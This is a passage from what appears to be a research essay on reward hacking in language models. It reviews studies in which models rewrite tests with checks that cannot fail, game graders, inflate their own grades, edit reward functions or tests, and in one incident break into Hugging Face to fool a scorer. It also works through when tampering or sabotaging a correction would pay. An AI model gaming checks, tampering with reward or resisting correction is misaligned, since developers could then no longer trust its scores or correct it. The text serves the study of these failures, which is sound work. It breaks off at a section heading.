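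The same thing happened in SmolLM2-135M, which has only 135 million parameters and could hardly have worked out what a monitor would miss. The model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for using any of four emphatic words. When a monitor penalised three of the words, the model learned to use the fourth consistently. It had also used that word often when trained without a penalty.

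Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties have this effect, so their results don't show how common it is. They also applied the penalties from the start of reinforcement learning, so they did not test penalties on an exploit that reward had already made dominant.

### A second exploit without a patch

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the models that stopped rewriting their tests and later resumed used a different method the second time, although nobody had changed the grader. Their early rewrites contained real checks, but in the later ones they replaced the checks with statements that could not fail. This pattern recurred across five random seeds for both Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

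The researchers suggest that the honest attempts in between helped the models learn what counts as a passing output, but they tested only whether a shortage of honest reward causes the return to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer problems, did return. The researchers also capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, and the lower they set the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

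Reward-seeking and reinforced heuristics both predict that a model would use an exploit when honest attempts rarely pass. A reward-seeking model would choose the exploit because it has a better chance of passing. Even if the model made no such comparison, training would favour the exploit because few honest answers would earn reward.

The models rewrote the tests from the first step, before reward could have taught them to. These early rewrites contained ordinary checks, which a model might write simply because it has seen many programs with tests attached, so they may not be evidence of deliberate search.

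The researchers also examined the models' internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, recorded the activations and used the average difference as a direction representing that concept. A direction for "shortcut" separated hacking from other attempts very well. A direction for awareness of being evaluated became moderately more active in Phi-4-mini-instruct and stayed largely flat in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers take this to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as taking an opportunistic shortcut, not as a strategy aimed at the evaluator.

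The sentence pairs weaken that conclusion. In one "shortcut" example, a speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures. The speaker is reasoning about how to score well, so a high reading on this direction could reflect the same kind of reasoning that deliberate search requires.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most persistent patching. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings governed by written rules. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A model reads the rules and proposes a plan, and a second language model works out the consequences and scores them. After each iteration, the system patches every successful loophole with a new written rule, which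 it adds to the prompt.

A plan that breaks a rule earns nothing. Any other plan earns

reward = η + q

where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q is the plan's rank within its group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most runs lasted 10 iterations of six plans each. Liu and colleagues extended five runs to 100 iterations, and the loopholes kept accumulating:

| Setting | Loopholes found in 100 iterations | Iteration with the best score |
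|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 12 |
| US federal procurement | 46 | 50 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 |

These totals probably overstate the number of different exploits. Liu and colleagues report that later, low-scoring plans often kept the old mechanism but sounded more compliant with the new rules. Many of the automatically written patches had blocked one form of a loophole but left others open.

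The continuing discoveries resemble the search that the reward-seeking account predicts, but the experimental setup gave the model much of its reason to search. The prompt contains the scoring rubric, every patch so far, and an instruction to get a high score, so a model that only followed instructions would also look for a plan that the patches still allow. The reward also includes a bonus for beating the previous best, which few ordinary graders give.

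A comparison with frozen copies of the model, whose parameters never changed, gives some evidence about how the trained model found new loopholes. With the same budget of 60 plans, a frozen copy that also read a growing list of patches matched 43% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed, while the trained model matched 61%. A frozen copy that saw no new patches matched 54%. Reading about closed loopholes therefore did not, by itself, help the model find others. The gain came from the updates, as selection would predict, although the updates could also have made the model better at searching.

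In another test, the model could not reliably tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher. Liu and colleagues use this result to argue that the plans exploit the rules rather than the simulator's quirks. The result also makes it less likely that the model chose its plans by accurately forecasting their reward. The model wrote its plans without a separate reasoning stage, so there is no reasoning to check for such forecasts.

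### From familiar exploits to unfamiliar ones

If training strengthens only separate habits, practicing one exploit shouldn't help with an unrelated one. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a test of this using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers therefore finetuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

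When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

A set of separate habits would produce less than that, but the behavior isn't necessarily a search for reward. GPT-OSS had learned to hack by imitating examples, without any reward. Every problem description also contained hints from which a reader could in principle deduce the exploit, so a habit of acting on suspicious details would carry over to new kinds of exploit too. Finetuning mostly made the models more reliable at finding exploits they could already find on request.

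In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used only reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks, and never told the models that exploits existed. In one environment, they varied the tests to try to prevent any single exploit from working on all of them. Both models still found one that did, by interfering with software that all the tests relied on, which comes close to reward tampering. This exploit did not become dominant. GPT-OSS more often overwrote test files or read out the expected answers, and Kimi more often wrote the expected answers into its code. Yudelson and Ivanov think the general exploit might have become dominant in a longer run.

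GPT-OSS's reasoning in this study often reads like deliberate search. In most attempts where it hacked, it first thought about how to solve the problem, then wrote something like "but we can cheat" and considered at length how to do so. But these transcripts come from a model already rewarded for hacking in training, so we can't tell from them whether it reasoned this way before its first successful hack.

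The trained models also hacked more in new environments. One of these tested whether a model would use more processors than it should to speed up a calculation. The trained model used a different hack, doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the results during the timed run. This hack may not have been new to the model, since those found in training included computing answers before a timer started.

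In other new environments, the models hardly searched for exploits. They often tried the first one they thought of and then stopped. In a maze environment, a model could have found the file containing the reward function by looking around the file system. It often didn't look very hard, but the few times it found the file, it exploited the function successfully.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them over honest attempts. They argue that a general drive for reward should have increased hacking fairly evenly wherever reward was available. Their conclusion fits the results well, but a reward-seeker that is bad at exploring would behave similarly. Training included a slight length penalty, which may have discouraged exploration, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not have trained the models long enough.

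An agent instructed to search for exploits can find many more. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on another model, describes how developers set an agent to look for exploits in their training environments. The agent found many that the developers had not observed during training. They closed these and reran the agent until it could find no successful exploit in any environment. A patch therefore need not lead to another exploit. The agent's success also suggests that the models in training had not searched as thoroughly, or at least not as well.

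### Signs of deliberate search

The clearest sign of a search would be attempts at a new exploit before any of them has earned reward. A rise in such attempts isn't enough by itself, because eliminating the old exploit can raise the share of every other behaviour. Suppose 90% of the model's programs exit early and 0.1% return memorised answers. If training eliminates early exits and leaves the other programs in their old proportions, the share with memorised answers rises to 1% even if none of them has been rewarded. Only a share well above 1% would need another explanation.

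Failed exploits would also help distinguish reward-seeking from reinforced heuristics. When every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so GRPO reinforces none of them. Reinforcement therefore gives no reason to expect failed exploits to become more frequent or better aimed at the new grader, whereas a model searching for a new exploit might try several before one worked.

Two ways of gaming code may use the same tricks, so transfer is more informative between exploits with little in common, such as gaming code and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between these two in both directions. Training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate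 of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Separate habits can't easily explain this, but a general tendency to take the easy route could. The case for deliberate search would be stronger if the model flattered people only where it believed a grader rewarded flattery.

A model that is searching should also find a new exploit sooner than an equally able model that has never hacked. If a model produces the exploit by chance with probability p, and each step samples N answers, the first example should appear after about 1/(Np) steps. With 256 answers per step and a probability of one in 10,000, that is about 39 steps. If a former hacker repeatedly found the exploit in two or three steps, chance at that rate would not explain it.

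Existing comparisons don't isolate this effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling that has had further reinforcement learning, and finds that R1-Zero hacks substantially more on the same tasks. But reinforcement learning can also make a model more capable, and a more capable model may find more loopholes whatever its motives.

A closer comparison would train two copies of one model on the same exercises, one with the flawed grader and one with the strict grader, and compare them once they solve equally many exercises honestly. Before giving both copies a grader with an unfamiliar loophole, the researchers would need to measure how often each already produces the exploit. Otherwise, if the copy trained with the flawed grader exploited the loophole sooner, that might only be because it already produced the exploit more often. Even with this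 measurement, a small lead would be weak evidence of searching. In six runs by Lyu and colleagues that began with only two kinds of empty answer, exploits took hold in 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps, although nothing suggests that the model was searching for them.

Even a large lead would not prove that the model was seeking reward, since looking for loopholes can be a reinforced habit. GPT-OSS's "but we can cheat" may be an example. We would expect such a habit to be strongest on tasks like those where it was rewarded, and Yudelson and Ivanov found roughly this pattern.

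## Tampering with the corrected signal

In the coding example, a program that returns memorised answers fools the strict grader without changing it. A program would be tampering with the reward if it instead rewrote the grader's script to give every submission full marks, or overwrote the score after the grader stored it.

### What counts as tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process. This excludes "gaming", where an agent earns unintended reward from a reward function that it leaves alone. An agent can tamper with the function by changing the program that computes the reward or the feedback that developers use to update it. It can also tamper with the function's input by corrupting the information the program receives. In the coding example,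 an agent that rewrites the grader's script tampers with the function, while one that intercepts the returned value before the comparison and substitutes the right answer tampers with the input. Preventing developers from installing a correction also counts as tampering, because updates are part of the reward process.

Whether an exploit counts as tampering depends on which part of the system one regards as the grader, and on what its designers took for granted. Early exit is a borderline case, since developers who think of the pytest process as part of the grader could reasonably call ending it early mild tampering. Timers are also ambiguous, because one could treat a timer as part of the grader or as an instrument that the grader reads. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, cites reports from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous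 capabilities, of frontier models manipulating the timer in an evaluation.

Under the heuristic account, if a model that used to exit early later rewrites the grader's script, the new behavior may be a fairly small extension of an old habit.

### Future rewards and present standards

Everitt and colleagues analyse a small grid world with a flawed reward, a way to correct it and a way to tamper with it. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters set the value of a rock and of a diamond, each either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the parameters change to the intended values. The agent can also flip a parameter itself by stepping on that parameter's square.

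Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond. A standard reinforcement learning agent, in the sense Everitt and colleagues give the term, chooses its actions to maximise

sum over future steps t of R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the grid at step t and Θ_t is whatever the parameters are at that step. If the agent sets both parameters to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area, it receives 3 per step. Under the corrected settings, it can receive at most 1. The agent therefore gains by tampering, and it gains because it values whatever its future reward function will output.

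Now suppose that at step k the agent judges all future states by its present parameters instead:

sum over future steps t of R(S_t; Θ_k)

The present parameters give +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, so two rocks in the goal area are worth 2, and adding the diamond lowers the total to 1. Flipping the diamond parameter would only lead the agent to push in the diamond later, which it currently regards as a loss, so it has no reason to make its future reward function give higher rewards.

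An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function may still have a reason to resist the correction. Everitt and colleagues show that if such an agent considers how a changed function would alter its later actions, the only incentive it can have regarding the function is to preserve it. In the grid, this agent walks around the user and collects rocks, because passing the user would make it collect diamonds instead, which is a loss by its present standard. An agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions has no such incentive. It neither avoids the user nor touches the parameters, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

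Both results assume, among other things, that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other agents could read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The analysis applies to agents that choose actions by comparing expected rewards. It doesn't show that training a language model with a policy gradient produces such an agent, a claim Turner disputes. But it helps distinguish two things people mean by reward-seeking. A model might seek the largest number the reward process can be made to produce, or a high score from the grader as the developers wrote it. After a correction, both kinds of model would look for new exploits, but only the first would gain from rewriting the grader. A model that never tampers could therefore still be a reward-seeker of the second kind.

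### How a correction creates the incentive

Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper disappears when an agent already receives the maximum reward in every state. A model with a reliable exploit is in nearly the same position. If exiting early always gives a reward of 1.0 and no submission can score higher, the model can't increase its reward by rewriting the grader.

Suppose the developers install the strict grader and the model's honest attempts now earn 0.4 on average. Suppose also that trying to tamper with the reward has a 50% chance of earning 1.0 and otherwise earns nothing. The expected reward from tampering is 0.5, so a model that simply maximises expected reward would tamper. This incentive did not exist before the correction, while the exploit still worked.

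A penalty can remove it. If p is the chance of success, c the penalty for a failed attempt and h the expected reward from honest work, tampering pays as long as

p − (1 − p)c > h

With p at 0.5 and h at 0.4, the two sides are equal when c is 0.2. A larger penalty makes honest work the better choice.

This assumes that a model whose tampering fails also loses the reward for an honest answer. A capable model might submit honest work and tamper as well, so that it incurs only the penalty if the tampering fails. The table gives the penalty at which tampering stops increasing expected reward in each case, with the chance of success still at 50%.

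| Expected reward from honest work | Penalty needed if failure forfeits the honest answer | Penalty needed if the honest answer still counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.40 |

The incentive to tamper is strongest on exercises the model can rarely solve, and it weakens as the model gets better at honest work. As with fast retargeting, the incentive depends on the model's own estimates. A model that overestimates its chance of being caught will not tamper with the grader, even where tampering would succeed.

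Africa and Ting (2025) prove a more general version of the same point in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* ("Wireheading" is an older name for tampering with one's own reward, taken from experiments in which rats stimulated their brains through electrodes.) If a manipulating action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and work on the task earns at most r on average, then manipulation is better by at least 1 − r, however little the agent cares about the future. In the example above, the difference would be 0.6. The proof assumes that manipulation is always available and never fails, so it describes a grader with no protection.

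### How far ahead the model looks

In these calculations, the strict grader is already in place and the model wants reward for the current episode. Suppose instead that the developers say they will install the strict grader tomorrow, and the model could sabotage the installation. If it cares only about the current episode, it has no reason to try, because early exit earns a reward of 1.0 today whether or not the sabotage works.

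A model that also seeks reward in later episodes could gain from sabotage even if it received a large penalty in the current one. If it expects 100 more exercises and the correction would lower its reward by 0.6 on each, sabotage with a 50% chance of success would raise its expected reward by 30, before any penalty.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* draws a similar contrast. It describes a reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current episode, which makes it less likely to undermine future safety measures. Such a model may also be easy to notice, since it has little reason to hide from people who will catch it only after the episode ends. Redwood Research expects it might make brazen attempts to rescue a failing run, which, by the arithmetic above, could include tampering with a corrected grader.

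The essay contrasts this model with a "deployment influence-seeker", which wants its own patterns of thought to remain in use. Because retraining threatens that aim, an influence-seeker might hide its misbehaviour, or even that of other copies, so that developers see no need to intervene. It could leave a poorly guarded grader alone to avoid drawing attention, and developers might mistake its caution for a successful correction.

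The length of the episode also matters. A model assigned one short exercise may finish before any correction arrives, but a model given weeks of work could face a correction halfway through and lose reward it cares about. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research suggests giving such models smaller tasks. Developers could also save submissions and score them with a later version of the grader before updating the model. A model that knew this would have a reason to care about the later grader even if it cared only about the reward for its current work.

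Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, and it reports no experiment that varies the horizon while holding the opportunity to tamper fixed. Still, a model's failure to resist correction is weak evidence against reward-seeking, because a terminal reward-seeker with a short horizon would accept the correction too.

### When tampering has itself been rewarded

On the heuristic account, these incentives matter only if the model has learned to respond to them. A model trained to exit early has practised writing programs that do so, but it hasn't learned from that practice to look for the grader's files when those programs stop earning reward. The account therefore predicts little tampering after a correction, unless training rewarded tampering or something similar.

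Africa and Ting's experiment shows that tampering can spread quickly when training does reward it. They used REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.

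On summarisation, the self-grades exceeded the true scores by an average of about 0.92 when the self-grades determined the reward, and about 0.55 when they didn't. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an external grader and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20. On the other two tasks, the models hardly overrated themselves unless their grades determined the reward.

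Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summarisation because honest work on an ambiguous task offers a less certain reward, which makes the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. A simpler possible explanation is that grades can't exceed 1, so tasks with low true scores leave more room for inflation.

Either account could explain the inflation, because training rewarded high grades directly. The experiment also compares models trained separately under different rules. To study a correction, one would train a model on its own grades, switch the reward to an external grader, and see whether the model tried to regain control of the reward.

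### Anthropic's curriculum from 2024

A better test of the heuristic account's prediction would reward a model for milder exploits but never for tampering, and then give it a chance to tamper. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study Anthropic published in 2024, did this by training a Claude model on a series of environments that it could game in progressively more serious ways. The early ones rewarded it for flattering users, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the last environment, used only for testing, the model had access to a file containing what looked like its own reward function.

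The model tampered with its reward in well under 1% of trials. According to the study, it rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also edited the tests that might have exposed the change. Turner gives the count as 8 in about 33,000, and he may have meant the narrower group of seven. A version of the model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

The researchers then retrained the model not to game the early environments. This made tampering in the last environment less common but did not eliminate it. The retraining resembles a correction, except that it penalised only the milder exploits and not the tampering itself.

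Turner takes the study as support for his view. The model could see that it could change the reward function, and its training had pushed it towards this kind of behaviour, but it almost always left the function alone. A system that primarily sought a larger reward signal should have changed the function far more often.

The opposing reading starts from the comparison with the helpful model. The trained model sometimes rewrote a reward function, although no one had rewarded it for doing so, and training on milder exploits caused the difference between the two models. On this reading, the trained model had begun to learn something more general than flattery and falsifying checklists, and stronger models might learn it more thoroughly.

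The low rate of tampering is good evidence that the model's main aim was not to raise its reward signal, if it understood what the file did and believed that editing it would work. The rise from zero shows that practice with milder exploits can carry over to tampering. But altering a checklist that determines the model's reward is already close to altering the reward function, so the heuristic account can also explain a small amount of tampering. Frequent tampering after training on flattery alone would have been harder for that account to explain.

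Even a low rate of tampering could matter if training continued, because if the tampering earned reward, training could then make it common. With 256 answers per step, 45 cases in 32,768 trials would mean about one case every three steps, and Turner's count would mean one every 16 steps.

### Turner's test for a reward optimizer

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, it would rather get the reward than the pizza. The definition concerns the agent's choices and doesn't require it to represent reward explicitly. Turner later added that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods.

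Turner has since stated what would prove his prediction wrong. A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major AI laboratory or a credible replication would have to describe a model trained by reinforcement learning that met three conditions:

- Offered a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it picks the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
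- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or finetuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or a stored value, or by deceiving the process that assigns reward. Unintended ways of completing the task don't count.

He also predicts where such behaviour would come from. Language models are trained on many descriptions of clever AI systems that pursue reward, and they may come to act out this stereotype. To refute this prediction, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour appears in a model trained on no text about AI, that it persists after they reliably remove the stereotype, or that reinforcement learning alone accounts for it.

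The first test has a high threshold, and a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to its motives. A model that tampered in half of its opportunities would fail, though that rate would still worry its developers. A committed reward-seeker would also fail if it thought tampering was unlikely to succeed, so researchers would need to check that the model believed the offer of reward.

A model could also tamper in more than 70% of cases out of habit, without valuing reward, if ordinary training had reinforced tampering often enough. That result would refute Turner's forecast but would not settle the dispute about motives. The test would be most informative with a model whose training had never rewarded tampering or anything similar.

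Africa and Ting's self-grading models meet part of the standard. Through policy-gradient training, they learned to inflate the grades they gave their own work, without instructions to seek reward. But they never had to choose between reward and the task. Mistral-7B still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades. The experiment covered only three tasks and two fairly small models, and it rewarded the inflation directly.

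### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about motive. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated, and they conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and that interest was the main motive for about 60. Another AI model assigned these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

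One would expect this focus on the scorer from reward-seekers with no honest way to succeed, and many of the agents did have impossible tasks. But this also means the incident doesn't meet Turner's first condition, since an agent can't choose to complete an impossible task. Some agents also risked their own scores by running experiments to help the others, which a model seeking only its own reward would avoid. However, several of those agents believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they may have thought they were risking little.

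## How a reinforced exploit fades under the corrected reward

Suppose training continues under the strict grader, and the model neither finds a new exploit nor tampers with the reward. It can keep exiting early, which now earns nothing, or try to solve the exercises. If the heuristic account is right, early exits should undergo extinction, which people usually expect to be slow. A policy with only two actions is enough to show when that expectation holds.

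### Extinction with two actions

Let p be the probability that the model exits early and 1 − p the probability that it works honestly. If honest work earns r on average and an early exit earns D less, the expected reward is

V = (1 − p)r + p(r − D) = r − Dp

It is convenient to describe the policy by its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 when the two actions are equally likely and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. A policy gradient moves z in the direction that raises V, at a speed set by the learning rate η, so

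dz/dt = −ηDp(1 − p)

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) derive a more general equation for policies with many possible outputs in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In its simplest case, each output has its own score (a logit), which changes at a rate given by the output's probability times its advantage. With two scores instead of a single z, the log-odds fall twice as fast, as if η were doubled.

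The exploit fades slowly because of the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training teaches the model that honest work earns more reward by comparing honest attempts with early exits, so it needs examples of both. When exiting early is an entrenched habit, the model rarely makes an honest attempt, so there is little to compare.

Integrating the equation gives the time the policy needs to fall from a starting probability p₀ to 0.5:

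T = [2 ln(o) + o − 1/o] / (ηD), where o = p₀ / (1 − p₀)

For p₀ = 0.99, o is 99 and T is about 108/(ηD). For p₀ = 0.9, o is 9 and T is about 13/(ηD). If ηD were 0.5 per training step, the first model would need about 216 steps and the second about 27, although their exploit rates might look similar on a chart. The first model would spend about 190 of its 216 steps reducing its exploit rate from 99% to 90%.

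GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes these figures. If every early exit earns one fixed reward and every honest attempt another, that standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)) in a large group. The equation becomes

dz/dt = −η√(p(1 − p))

and the time to reach 0.5 is 2(√o − 1/√o) / η. This comes to about 19.7 units of 1/η from 0.99 and 5.3 from 0.9. The division enlarges the updates most when nearly all the answers are alike, so it helps most with an entrenched exploit.

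| Starting probability of the exploit | Time to 50%, plain policy gradient (units of 1/(ηD)) | Time to 50%, with GRPO's division (units of 1/η) | Chance that 16 answers include an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 108 | 19.7 | 15% |
| 0.999 | 1,013 | 63 | 1.6% |

The equation is symmetrical, so extinction slows again near the end. With a plain policy gradient, the exploit takes about 13 units to fall from 50% to 10% and another 95 to reach 1%. By then the model rarely exits early, so training has few early exits to discourage. Some of the exploit is likely to remain when developers stop training, which affects whether it later returns.

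### Groups without a learning signal

The last column of the table illustrates slow extinction. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to an exercise and all 16 exit early. The strict grader scores them all zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens to about 85% of groups at p = 0.99 and more than 98% at p = 0.999. If a training step contains 16 such groups, fewer than one step in four includes any honest attempt at p = 0.999.

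Under a plain policy gradient, these empty groups don't add to the delay the equation predicts. Averaged over many groups of 16, the update is still 15/16 of what the equation gives, but progress comes in occasional jumps, so two runs with the same settings may drop at quite different times. Under GRPO, empty groups do add a delay, because dividing by the standard deviation can't amplify a group whose answers all score the same. In groups of 16, the fall from 0.99 takes about 33 units of 1/η instead of 19.7.

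Shang and colleagues prove that very improbable outputs would have little effect on the gradient for a long time even if training could compute it exactly over all possible outputs, so better sampling wouldn't remove the underlying problem.

An honest attempt must also succeed to weaken the exploit. If a model with p at 0.99 solves an exercise in 5% of its honest attempts, it produces a successful honest answer once in 2,000 attempts, so about 0.8% of groups of 16 would contain one. D in the equation is 0.05 for this exercise, so extinction takes twenty times as long as on an exercise where the model's honest attempts always succeed.

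*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at the start, learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The two-action equation predicts that reaching 50% takes roughly six times as long from 0.5% as from 3.5%, so Qwen3-1.7B may just have needed a longer run. The comparison is loose because the models also differ in size and generation.

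### What makes extinction faster

A penalty for the exploit increases D. If honest work always earns 1, changing the reward for an early exit from 0 to −1 raises D from 1 to 2 and halves the time the exploit takes to fade under a plain policy gradient. The effect is much larger on hard exercises. If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, the same penalty raises D from 0.05 to 1.05, because even a failed honest attempt now scores better than an early exit. The share of groups of 16 answers that provide a training signal rises from 0.8% to about 15%. A group in which all 16 answers exit early still provides none, since they all score −1.

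With GRPO, the size of the penalty makes no difference when a group contains only two different rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between them. A penalty of 10 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The size does matter when a group contains at least three different rewards, for example because some honest attempts pass and others fail.

Partial credit for progress on an exercise is another way to reward honest attempts that don't fully succeed. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviours they almost never produced at the start if near misses also raised the reward. However, Shang and colleagues report that rewarding partly correct answers can hold back further improvement if a model is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

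Developers can also make the model try the alternative more often by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less likely choices more common. In the two-action case, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds, so a model that works honestly 1% of the time would do so about 9% of the time. The chance of at least one honest attempt among 16 answers rises from 15% to 78%. But a real language model makes thousands of choices in writing one program, and the same temperature would probably ruin many of its honest solutions.

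Many training methods also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model. If the penalty has weight β and the reference has log-odds z_ref, the equation becomes

dz/dt = −ηp(1 − p)[D + β(z − z_ref)]

The penalty speeds up extinction if the reference model was saved before the model learned the exploit. If the reference exits early 1% of the time and the current model 99%, z − z_ref is about 9.2. With a typical β of 0.04, the penalty then adds about 0.37 to D. If the developers instead make the exploiting model the new reference when they install the strict grader, the penalty slows extinction by pulling the model back towards early exits.

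The simplest reason for an exploit to fade quickly is that the model never fully learned it. A hack rate of 80% falls to 50% in about a seventeenth of the time that a rate of 99% takes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report hacking at only 3% after 80 steps of correct reward, though it came back quickly when the flawed reward returned. In their main run under the flawed reward, the hack rate levelled off near 65%, so the model was still producing plenty of other answers. The heuristic account should predict a quick decline from such a rate, so the decline is not evidence of reward-seeking.

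### When reinforcement learning teaches a model to switch

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies how training changes a model's readiness to give up a familiar action. The models play a text game in which an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out, with a key and a hammer beside it. In most games the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing, but in a few games only the hammer works. A failed attempt looks the same in both kinds of game, so for the most reliable rules the best policy is to try the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two.

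The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player, so they could control how often a model saw the switch before reinforcement learning began. When the scripted player switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts learned to switch. When it switched in at most one of every 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs did. Those runs reduced the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

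The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. A run had an even chance of learning when this number was about 35, a one-in-ten chance when it was 10 and a nine-in-ten chance when it was 80. The total number of attempts was a poorer predictor. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, because a second winning attempt in the same group adds little. More training also helped. At one in 232, where no run had learned to switch, 15 of 20 runs learned with four or eight times as much training.

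As a rough illustration, suppose the coding model trains on 16 groups of 16 answers per step and honest attempts succeed 40% of the time. At p = 0.99, about one group per step would contain a successful honest answer, so it would take about 35 steps to get 35 such groups. At p = 0.999, it would take about 340. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so real figures could be very different.

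A full correction should be easier to learn from than the game in one respect. In the game, the key still wins most of the time, so training keeps reinforcing it while the model fails to discover the hammer. Under the strict grader, an early exit never earns reward, so a group made up entirely of early exits neither strengthens nor weakens the exploit. The game is closer to a partial repair, where the exploit still earns reward on most exercises.

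The two-action equation predicts that dividing advantages by the standard deviation speeds up the change, but runs that did this needed about one and a half times as many successful groups. This may be partly because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used AdamW, which already adjusts each update for the recent size of the gradients and so would cancel much of the boost from larger advantages. With a simpler optimizer that doesn't make this adjustment, runs needed two to three times as many groups. Since developers commonly use AdamW for language models, the times in the table are better for ranking cases than for predicting how many steps each will take. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also raised the number of groups needed by about half, as expected when the starting model hardly ever switches.

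The pattern of learning makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine tested obstacles, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. An exploit that depends on one general habit could likewise disappear from many exercises at once, including those on which the model never tried honest work. A broad, sudden drop in the exploit under the new grader is therefore weaker evidence of a changed belief about reward than it first appears.

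The trained models also change their approach within a game after two failures, with no further training. A coding agent that can run the tests and see an early exit fail might do the same. Its behaviour would look like fast retargeting, even if it had only learned to try something else when a familiar method stops working.

### Interventions in Countdown-Code

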